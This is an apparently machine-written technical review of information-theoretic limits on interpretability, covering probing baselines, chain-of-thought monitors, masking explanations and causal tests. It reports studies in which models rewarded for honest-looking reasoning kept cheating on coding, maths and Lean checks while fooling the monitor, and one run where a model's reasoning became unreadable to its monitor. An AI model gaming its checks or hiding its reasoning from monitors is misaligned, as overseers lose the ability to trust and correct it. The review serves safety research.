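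The second bound, Garg's, helps when there is little information, where the earlier entropy bound on R² is weakest. If Z is θ, uniformly distributed and unrelated to W, Garg's bound becomes R² ≤ 6I, which falls to zero with I, whereas the entropy bound never falls below 0.30. But Garg's bound reaches 1 at a quarter of a bit, where the entropy bound still limits R² to about 0.50.

### Lower scores on less informative data

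Garg's main simulation uses the earlier task of pooling studies into one estimate. Each example contains 32 studies, each with an estimate and its sampling variance, σ². The network should weight each study by 1/(σ² + τ²), so it has to infer τ², the variance of the true effect across studies. The sum of these weights is the total precision.

Garg trained transformers with 3,345 to 793,601 parameters to predict the overall effect, then probed their activations for τ² and the logarithm of the total precision. The simple inputs W were the reported sampling variances, and the full input also included the estimates.

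He also tested the networks on data with much larger sampling errors. In the median study, sampling error accounted for 31% of the total variance in the original data and 71% in the new data. The results below are for the largest network, averaged over five training runs.

| Variable and data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total precision, original data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |
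| Total precision, noisier data | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 82% |
| τ², original data | 0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 84% |
| τ², noisier data | 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 85% |

The probe's scores for both variables fell on the noisier data, but the ceilings fell by a similar proportion, so the share of headroom stayed at about 80%. The small differences in that share are within the variation between training runs. Without the ceilings, the scores would suggest that the network represents both variables less well on the noisier data. Conditional probing, which measures what the activations add to W, would also have been misleading without a ceiling, because its gain for total precision fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

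Weak identification caused most of the loss. For total precision, the ceiling fell by 0.36, while the floor rose by only 0.08. Fisher information helps explain the fall. If the overall effect were known, one study's information about τ² would be 1/(2(σ² + τ²)²), so doubling the study's total variance would cut its information to a quarter.

The largest network's squared error was 12 times higher on the noisier data, even though its share of headroom was stable. On the original data, its error was within 3% of the error of a predictor that knows the true τ², but on the noisier data it was about twice the predictor's. Some of this gap may be unavoidable, because the network has to infer τ² from weaker evidence. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing τ², so his results do not show how much of the gap comes from poor use of the available information.

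Outside a simulation, an experimenter has to estimate the ceiling by training decoders on the full input. Like probes, these decoders can miss information, which makes the estimated ceiling too low and inflates the share of headroom the probe appears to recover. When Garg used only linear decoders, the estimated ceiling for total precision on the original data was 0.63 instead of 0.82, and the probe appeared to recover 95% of the headroom. With nonlinear decoders and well-chosen summaries of the input, the estimates were close to the exact values in both simulations.

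### Genes, molecules and neurons

The second simulation imitates measurements of gene activity in single cells. Some of the variation between cells is biological, and some comes from the instrument, which counts only a sample of the molecules in each cell. A larger sample, or greater sequencing depth, means less noise. Garg probed for a gene's effective precision, which depends on both kinds of variation, but calculated the floor from sequencing depth alone.

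In the simulation, weakening the evidence about biological variation without changing the target was enough to eliminate the headroom. So was making the target less sensitive to that variation without changing the evidence.

He then probed scGPT, a model trained on real single-cell data. He estimated the target from half the cells in each dataset and used the other half as input, so that the decoders that set the ceiling could not simply repeat the calculation that defined the target.

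| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, one donor | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Blood cells, several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| Breast tissue | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |
| Lung tissue | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |

The probe recovered a similar share of headroom for the first two scores, although the scores themselves look very different. In the first dataset, sequencing depth alone accounts for most of the score. The shares may understate what scGPT contains, because its probes used only 64 combinations of its activations, while the floors and ceilings used every available feature.

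For chemistry, Garg fine-tuned TabPFN to predict the difference between two energies of a molecule, without training it on either energy separately. Probes for the individual energies recovered 69% and 82% of the headroom above a floor based on the molecule's general properties. These shares changed little across four floors, each using more information than the last.

He also applied the method to recordings from an animal's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. A device pushed the animal's arm, and a probe used the neurons' activity to predict the change in force that followed. Along one axis, the probe had an R² of 0.75, compared with a ceiling of 0.99 estimated from the arm's earlier state and the programmed push. The ceiling is only a reference point here, because the neurons also receive signals that the experimenters did not record, and these could carry information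 about the force that is missing from the measured input.

### Published claims about language models

For probes of language models, Garg based the floor on simple descriptions of the text, such as counts of the two- to four-character sequences in a name. In principle, they can contain as much information as the text itself, so the floor measures how much a decoder can learn from such descriptions using only the probe's training labels. Any gain above the floor can come from knowledge the model learned in training or from its computation on the input. The comparison is therefore closer to measuring usable information than mutual information.

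Garg used the known ceiling of 1 for Othello. He had no way to estimate the ceiling for the other probes, so he set it to 1 as well. The calculated shares are only approximate. A share is too low if the true ceiling is below 1, and too high if a better decoder could learn more from the text, because the floor should then be higher.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the locations of places and the dates of people, works and events. Garg compared their published scores with floors based on spelling.

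| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe's R², 7B model | Probe's R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Date, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Date, entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The spelling of a place name is surprisingly informative about its location, but the probes for places worldwide and in the US still recover 63% to 77% of the headroom. The New York City results are much weaker evidence. The smaller model's score is below the floor, and the larger model's is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Borough names and numbers in the place names could explain both scores.

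For Othello, the most informative floor uses which player placed a disc on each tile and when, but does not simulate flips. It identifies tiles as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. A linear probe on Othello-GPT reaches 74%, so its score does not show that the network keeps track of flips. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead, a linear probe reaches 99%, compared with a floor of 81%, and recovers 92% of the headroom. The network must therefore contain the effects of flips in a form that a linear probe can read.

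The result for nonlinear probes on the "black" and "white" labels is less clear. Garg's nonlinear probe was 89% accurate and recovered 45% of the headroom. But he trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues had used, and their best nonlinear probes reached 98%, which would be about 90% of the headroom above the same floor. The moves without flips explain the linear probe's score on these labels, but not the best nonlinear probes' scores. The share recovered also depends on the choice of floor. If the floor uses only the move number and the tile's position, its accuracy drops to 62% and the share for Garg's nonlinear probe rises from 45% to 72%.

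A third set of probes came from Marks and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true along a single direction. In most of their datasets, a statement's wording alone predicts whether it is true little better than chance. The exceptions are two datasets of statements that compare numbers, where predictions from wording alone are 97% and 99% accurate, so a probe's high accuracy within those two is weak evidence about the model.

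A better approach is to train a probe on one kind of statement and test it on another. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish-English translations, and probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96% to 99% accurate on negated translations. The corresponding floors were at chance, so wording cues from the training data cannot explain this transfer.

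Other transfers failed. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was 7% accurate for the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate for the 70-billion-parameter one. Because the test set was balanced, reversing every answer in the 7% case would give 93% accuracy, so by Fano's inequality the 13-billion-parameter model's activations carry at least 0.63 bits about whether a statement is true. The probe had learned a rule whose meaning reversed between the two datasets. Transfer tests show whether a direction keeps the same meaning across datasets, which an information measure cannot reveal.

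The probes for user attributes had the least headroom. Their accuracies were 94% to 98%, each within the 95% confidence interval for a text classifier's accuracy. A second set of probes, which researchers use to steer the chatbot's responses, scored slightly below the floor on every attribute.

Part of the floor came from the writing style of the models that role-played the users. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. The published probes could still be reading an internal representation of the user. Testing this would require conversations whose text does not reveal the attribute.

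The normalised score is also unstable when there is so little room above the floor. For age, the floor is 98%, so a difference of one percentage point between the probe and the floor changes the score by about half. Garg therefore compares the accuracies directly for age.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can use another model as a monitor, which reads this text and predicts whether the answer will have some property, such as containing code that cheats on its tests. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on these monitors.

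Here the view Y is the written reasoning, X is the prompt, O is the final output and Z is a property of the output. The monitor sees X and Y and has to predict Z. The useful quantity is the uplift, the amount by which the best monitor that reads the reasoning is more accurate than the best one that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 I(Z;Y|X)), with I in nats

The upper limit on the gain in accuracy can be halved, because the proof adds up the changes in the probabilities of all values of Z, and the gain is never more than half that sum. If the reasoning carries 0.1 bits of information about Z, the published limit of 37 percentage points falls to 19.

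Reasoning can be highly informative about the output without helping the monitor at all. The information that the reasoning carries about the output has two parts:

I(O;Y|X) = I(Z;Y|X) + I(O;Y|Z,X)

Only the first part concerns the property of interest. If the reasoning determines the variable names in a program but gives no information about whether the program will cheat, all the information is in the second part. Mutual information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for uplift but not sufficient.

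Information about Z may not improve accuracy. Suppose 10% of outputs involve cheating, and reading the reasoning raises the estimated probability of cheating to 30% for some outputs and lowers it for the rest. The best guess is still "no cheating" for every output, so the reasoning doesn't make the guesses more accurate, although it could help developers decide which outputs to check.

Anwar and colleagues also use Fano's inequality to calculate how much information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy on a yes-or-no property that is equally likely to be true or false given the prompt. Hellman and Raviv's bound gives the lowest accuracy that the best monitor could have with that much information.

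| Information in the reasoning about the property | Highest possible accuracy of the best monitor | Lowest possible accuracy of the best monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.119 bits | 70% | 56% |
| 0.531 bits | 90% | 77% |
| 0.919 bits | 99% | 96% |

Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% takes at least 0.41 more bits, and raising it from 90% to 99% takes almost as many again. These figures assume a balanced property, and a rare one would require fewer bits.

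Real monitors also perform worse than the best possible monitor. A monitor has to work out what output the reasoning will lead to, and then judge whether that output has the property. Anwar and colleagues show that the monitor's excess log loss is at most the sum of the errors from these two steps. They call the first error the information gap, although the text may contain all the information and the monitor may just be unable to interpret it. They call the second the elicitation error. If a model monitors its own reasoning and uses its own probabilities to predict the output, the information gap is zero. This could explain an earlier finding that a model trained to disguise its reasoning was best monitored by itself.

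One experiment produced a large information gap. The researchers rewarded a small model for solving equations while leading the monitor to predict a wrong answer, and for high mutual information between its reasoning and its output. In one of five training runs, the model began to write in a form the monitor could not follow. That run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information, because the estimate used the model's own probabilities rather than the monitor's. The model also became much worse at solving the equations.

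### What the mutual information reward achieved

In their main experiments, Anwar and colleagues trained models on tasks they could cheat on. In a coding task, a program only had to pass two visible tests. In a maths task, the checker accepted any negative number. In a third task, models had to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the checker accepted anything that compiled.

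The researchers compared three rewards: one for passing the check, one that also rewarded reasoning the monitor rated as honest, and one that added a bonus for mutual information between reasoning and output. They calculated the bonus by comparing an output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability given the reasoning from each of 16 attempts at the same prompt. This is a form of InfoNCE, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits, per output.

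The table shows the results at the end of training. The last column, calculated from the cheating rates, is the accuracy of a monitor that always gives the more common answer.

| Task and reward | Outputs that cheat | Monitor's accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, check only | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Coding, with monitor | 72% | 28% | 72% |
| Coding, with monitor and information | 12% | 89% | 88% |
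| Maths, check only | 99% | 32% | 99% |
| Maths, with monitor | 97% | 6% | 97% |
| Maths, with monitor and information | 1% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean, check only | 85% | 16% | 85% |
| Lean, with monitor | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Lean, with monitor and information | 26% | 51% | 74% |

The information bonus greatly reduced cheating in all three tasks. Without the bonus, rewarding models for honest-looking reasoning taught them to write it while cheating. In the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor missed most of the cheating even when the models had no incentive to fool it.

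The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence that the reasoning became more informative about cheating. In the theory, uplift means doing better than the best monitor that sees only the prompt, and that monitor can use the overall rate of cheating. With the information bonus, the real monitor was about as accurate as always giving the same answer on the coding task, and less accurate than that on the other two. These accuracies therefore do not demonstrate uplift as the theory defines it, though the monitor could still be useful in practice because a developer would not know the cheating rate in advance.

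The bonus could also have encouraged models to copy their outputs into their reasoning. Copying became common only in the Lean task, where 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete output. Removing the copied passages changed the monitor's accuracy by less than two percentage points in every task, so copying does not explain the results.

### Monitors that read outputs or activations

A monitor that reads both the reasoning and the output has at least as much information about Z as one that reads only the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues show that the best accuracies of the two monitors differ by at most √(2 I(Z;O|X,Y)). The difference can be large when the reasoning leaves important details open. For instance, the reasoning may describe a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes may depend on a later choice about how to pass a large matrix. Properties of the general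 plan are easier to predict from the reasoning.

In practice, a monitor may still do better with the reasoning than with the output. A program can contain enough evidence to show that it cheats, but in a form the monitor cannot analyse, while the intention to cheat is explicit in the reasoning. The reasoning then has more usable information for that monitor, even though it has less mutual information.

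A monitor could also read the model's activations. The model feeds each token it chooses back in as input, so its activations up to the end of the reasoning depend only on the prompt and the reasoning text. Anyone with both texts and the network's weights could compute them. If every token sequence produces different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for almost all weights, the activations contain exactly as much information about Z as the prompt and the reasoning do together.

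Activations provide extra information only if the text monitor lacks part of the input, such as hidden instructions, or if recording continues while the model writes its output. Otherwise, the best possible activation and text monitors are equally accurate, though a simple probe may still find the monitored property much more easily in the activations.

This comparison assumes that Z is a property of the output, as do the limits from Anwar and colleagues. They note that their analysis may not apply to properties of the model itself, such as whether it is aware of being tested.

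### How many queries an explanation needs

A common way to explain a network's answer is to mask parts of the input and see how the answer changes. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat masking as communication over a noisy channel. The hidden variable is the set of input parts that matter, and each masked input is a query whose answer carries limited information about that set.

The earlier limit on yes-or-no observations applies here too, divided by the C bits that each answer can carry. For M equally likely sets and an error of δ,

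n ≥ ((1 − δ) log M − 1) / C

Suppose 5 words out of 100 determine a network's answer. There are about 75 million possible sets of 5 words, so identifying the right one takes 26.2 bits. If each query has a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 11% of the time, C, the most information one query can give, is half a bit. Any algorithm then needs at least 46 queries to keep its chance of choosing the wrong set to 10%, even if it uses earlier answers to choose each query. An explanation based on 20 queries could not be that reliable.

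The hard part is choosing C. A deterministic network always gives the same answer to the same masked input, so repeating a query does not average out errors. The "noise" comes from interactions between words and from the unnatural text that masking creates. These effects can distort many queries in the same way, and then even the best algorithm may need far more than 46 queries.

A Fano-type bound from 2020 covers a related problem, membership inference, in which an attacker uses a network's activations to guess whether an example was in its training data. If half the candidates were in the training data and the activations carry at most 0.1 bits about membership, every attacker is wrong at least 32% of the time. A failed attack, like a failed probe, does not prove that the activations carry so little information.

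## Which interpretability claims do the limits constrain?

A limit on decoding applies to one hidden variable, one view and one population of inputs. Many interpretability claims go further and describe what a network uses or how it works. The table shows how much the limits constrain five common claims.

| Claim | Do the limits constrain it? | What else the claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| "This view cannot reveal Z" | Directly | An upper bound on the view's information about Z |
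| "The network represents Z" | In part | A score above what simple inputs already give |
| "The representation of Z got worse" | In part | Evidence that the data did not become less informative |
| "The network uses Z" | Only if the information is missing | Experiments that change the activations |
| "This is the mechanism" | No | Experiments that rule out rival mechanisms |

### What a view contains

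The claim that a view cannot reveal Z is safest when someone has limited the view on purpose, because a failed probe does not put an upper bound on the information in the view. *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* studies how adding noise to a network's activations limits how well anyone can reconstruct the inputs. Whoever adds the noise knows its distribution and can calculate a minimum variance for the reconstructions. The standard Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound, like the Cramér-Rao bound, covers only unbiased decoders.

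The claim also applies only to the view in question. An observer who has the weights and activations does not face the limit on masking that Karakaya and Ercetin derived in *The Query Channel* (2026). An observer who can only mask an image needs more queries as the image is divided into more segments. Naming the five important segments takes 26 bits when there are 100 segments and 36 bits when there are 400, which raises the minimum number of queries from 46 to 64, with the same noise and allowed error as in the earlier example with words. Karakaya and Ercetin also found query counts at which the best possible decoder would succeed but the usual methods still failed, so a bad explanation does not show that the limit applies.

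A claim that a network represents Z needs a score above the floor. Other concepts that correlate with Z in the test data can also inflate a probe's score. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify skin lesions, then tested it on photographs with an artificial microscope lens inserted. The network had never seen the lens in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. As the researchers inserted the lens into more of the melanoma pictures, raising the correlation between the two to 0.94, a linear probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. The probe could partly infer the lens from signs of melanoma, which the network had learned to detect. Their own method measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains once the other concepts are taken into account, and by this measure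 the lens scored less than 1% in the last two layers.

When a probe scores lower on one dataset than on another, the representation may be no worse, because the ceiling on the score can also be lower, as it was in Garg's simulations. A lower ceiling can't explain a difference between two layers on the same texts, because the ceiling is the same for both. If both layers' exact activations determine the prompt, a lower score means only that Z is harder to extract from that layer with this kind of probe.

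### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

Mutual information between Z and a layer depends on the inputs and on the network up to that layer. If we replaced all the later layers with ones that ignore Z, H(Z|Y) and the Bayes error would not change, even though the network would no longer use Z. Limits based on these quantities therefore cannot show that a network uses a variable, and they can rule it out only if the view contains everything the later layers receive.

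In 2020, two experiments showed that a probe can decode information that a network does not use for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed their sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. A control network saw only past-tense sentences in training, so tense could not help with the task. A second network was trained on an equally large sample of sentences with mixed tenses. The paper repeated this procedure for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The results for one of its designs are below.

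| Property | Probe's accuracy, property varied in training | Probe's accuracy, property held constant | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 50% |

Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% but remained nearly the same for both networks. In an artificial task, they inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The letter was irrelevant to the correct answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information.

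In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

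| Property removed | Linear probe's accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

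Probes could find phrase boundaries in BERT's activations fairly well, but removing the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal. The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for parts of speech, where removing random directions did much less harm than removing the part-of-speech information. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm.

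The result for phrases also depends on whether the word to be predicted is hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as BERT's training does, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than random removal did. They also state that a network cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. This is true of the best possible decoder but not of a linear probe, because later layers can combine activations nonlinearly.

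In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features.

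Removing features that ranked highly in both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The shared features were expected to have a larger effect because they were chosen partly for the model's sensitivity to them. But the experiment shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter. It also did not find features that turn honesty on or off. Among 800 test statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model did not become more accurate.

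Another test, called steering, adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations. This test also needs a control, and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares each added vector with a random vector of the same length. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map classified statements as true or false without error, but adding small vectors along its direction had no consistent effect on behaviour. These vectors were at most 8.6% of the activation vector's typical length, so this result alone doesn't show what longer ones would do.

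A network may use a variable even when steering that variable fails. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines a readable signal of failure in medical language models. The probe's confidence in a case did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). Yet erasing the signal lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, apparently because 88% of it overlapped with activity the model needed for the task. Successful steering is also hard to interpret. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* argues that steering produces activations that no prompt could produce. If so, the experiment shows how later layers respond to an artificial state, which may differ from what they do in normal use.

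### Whether an explanation describes the mechanism

Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analyses of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from AI research. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as in statistical hypothesis testing.

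Random networks pass such tests partly because their activations contain so much information about the prompt. If the activations determine the prompt, a flexible enough map can compute from them any intermediate value of any algorithm that takes the prompt as input. A researcher can then mistake these values for steps the network carries out, when the map computed them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) addresses this problem for causal abstraction, a method that matches parts of a network to steps of an algorithm and checks whether changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. With nonlinear maps, a random network can pass this check too.

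Researchers also look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the network's output when they replace the signals from everything else. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared equal-sized circuits that four automated methods found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

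The choice of replacement signals contributes to these errors. Geng and colleagues made edited versions, all the same size, of a circuit that compares years, and ranked them. Faithfulness was higher for the worse version in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

Even a correct circuit may not be the only way to do the task. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, He and colleagues found the smallest set of units that carries the answer by copying the units' activations from one input to another and checking whether the output followed. With a required success rate of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.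 Language models that differed only in their random starting weights also needed different numbers of attention heads for the same task.

Information theory does limit claims about mechanisms, but through a different quantity. He and colleagues consider every mechanism that would make a claim false, and ask how well an experiment can tell the true mechanism from the nearest of these. Let D be the average evidence per trial, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats. An experiment that is sure to confirm a true claim in the end, and has at most a probability α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

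ln(1/α) / D

trials. If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim.

In one example, a recurrent network and a simple chain of units produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so experiments that record only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart (D = 0). Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, or roughly 0.18 nats per trial. He and colleagues then registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models and confirmed 220 of them. Many such claims are only that some set of at most k heads can carry the answer, which leaves open how the heads work and whether other sets would do as well.

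Describing the activations accurately does not solve this problem. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that analysing each layer's activations separately is likely to find features that describe the statistics of the activations rather than the features the network computes with. The directions that theory can identify also may not be the most important ones. In *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), removing eight such directions reduced a model's preference for the right name in a sentence by 25%, while removing the eight principal components that capture the most variance reduced it by 60%.

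### Does noise make interpretability impossible?

In messages from November 2022, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt calls mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, a "non-starter" for preventing lethal harm from advanced AI. His 14 reasons include the limited resolution of sensors, the loss of detail in transmission, and feedback that turns differences too small to measure into large effects. Noise is only part of his case, but an argument from noise to impossibility would need four premises.

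| Premise | Exact activations | Lossy views |
|---|---|---|
| Observing a network loses information | False | True |
| Later processing cannot restore lost information | True, but nothing is lost | True |
| The lost information concerns the variables that matter | Does not arise | True of some variables and views |
| Interpretability is useless without certainty about these variables | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose |

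Software can copy a network's activations exactly, whereas sensors in a brain lose information. The exact activations almost surely determine the prompt. Rounded, noisy or partial views permanently lose information, but they may still preserve the one concept the observer wants to recover.

Remmelt's points about sensors and feedback mostly concern a network's effects on the world. Suppose Z is whether an answer will cause harm a year from now. That depends on people and events outside the network, so even exact activations leave much of Z uncertain. This limit applies to every method of prediction, including tests of behaviour. Remmelt accepts this, arguing that no inspection of a system, from inside or outside, would be enough. The limit does not stop an observer from finding out what the activations contain now.

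A different limit holds for exact activations. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses complexity to show that an explanation much simpler than the network must make substantial errors, as Karakaya and Ercetin summarise it. A counting argument shows part of the reason. There are fewer than 2^101 explanations of at most 100 bits, so they cannot exactly describe 2^1000 networks that all behave differently. But a researcher looking for one variable, such as the topic of a text, does not need to describe the whole network.

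Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue the opposite, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. This view is also unproven, and they describe their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" as a conjecture.

### Failures on rare cases

The pessimistic argument is stronger for rare cases. *Lurking in the noise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a network to a dangerous bacterium. A biologist's model explains 90% of the variation in how much protein the bacterium makes. The other 10% looks like noise, but it comes partly from a heat sensor that lets the bacterium survive sterilisation. The post argues that training shapes every part of a network, so the small part that an explanation misses may be the dangerous one.

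This worry applies even when no information is lost. A researcher with exact activations also has the part that the explanation leaves out, but may not look at it. The post offers an analogy, not a measurement. However, Anwar and colleagues saw cheating when they rewarded honest-looking reasoning, which lends some support to the post's warning about training against a monitor.

Averages hide rare failures in the same way. For the earlier attribute that 1% of texts have, always answering "no" is 99% accurate but finds no cases. The attribute's entropy is only 0.08 bits, so even a perfect view carries very little information about it by this measure. One possible view is blank. A second reveals half of the texts with the attribute and shows nothing for the rest. A third marks 10% of all texts, including every text with the attribute.

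| View | Information | Best accuracy | Information, balanced test set | Best accuracy, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 bits | 99% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Reveals half of the cases | 0.035 bits | 99.5% | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| Marks a tenth of all texts | 0.034 bits | 99% | 0.77 bits | 95% |

On the original population, the mark does not improve accuracy, because nine out of ten marked texts lack the attribute and "no" is still the best guess. But someone who read all the marked texts would find every case, while the view that reveals half of the cases would leave the rest hidden. A balanced test set, in which half of the texts have the attribute, shows the mark's advantage. The two tests differ only in the proportion of texts that have the attribute, not in how each view behaves on texts with or without it.

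A researcher can build a balanced test set only for an attribute they know about and can find or produce examples of. If a harmful behaviour occurs on one text in a million, its entropy is about 0.00002 bits, far below the error of any estimate of mutual information. A random sample would need about 3 million texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Average scores therefore cannot rule out such a behaviour, although someone who examines the right activations could still detect it.

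Guarantees that hold for every input in a range do not rely on averages, but they are still weak. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 before and after replacing one word with a synonym. In the worst layer, only 27% of the features that appeared in either top 20 appeared in both. GPT-2's next-word prediction also changed in 21% of such tests, so the autoencoder was not the only source of instability. Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to bound the change in features over a continuous range of inputs around each text. Even after they retrained an autoencoder for this purpose, only two or three of the 20 features were guaranteed to stay among the most active.

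Loose limits on the average case still have practical uses. Suppose a company plans to keep a 16-bit summary of a network's activations for each document, and later wants to identify which of a million equally likely documents the network had read. There are 65,536 possible summaries, so a decoder that has only the summary can be right at most 6.6% of the time. The company can calculate before collecting any data that reliable identification requires at least 20 bits per document. If a team reports 30% accuracy from the 16-bit summaries, either the decoder had another source of information, such as document length, or the test did not use a million equally likely documents.
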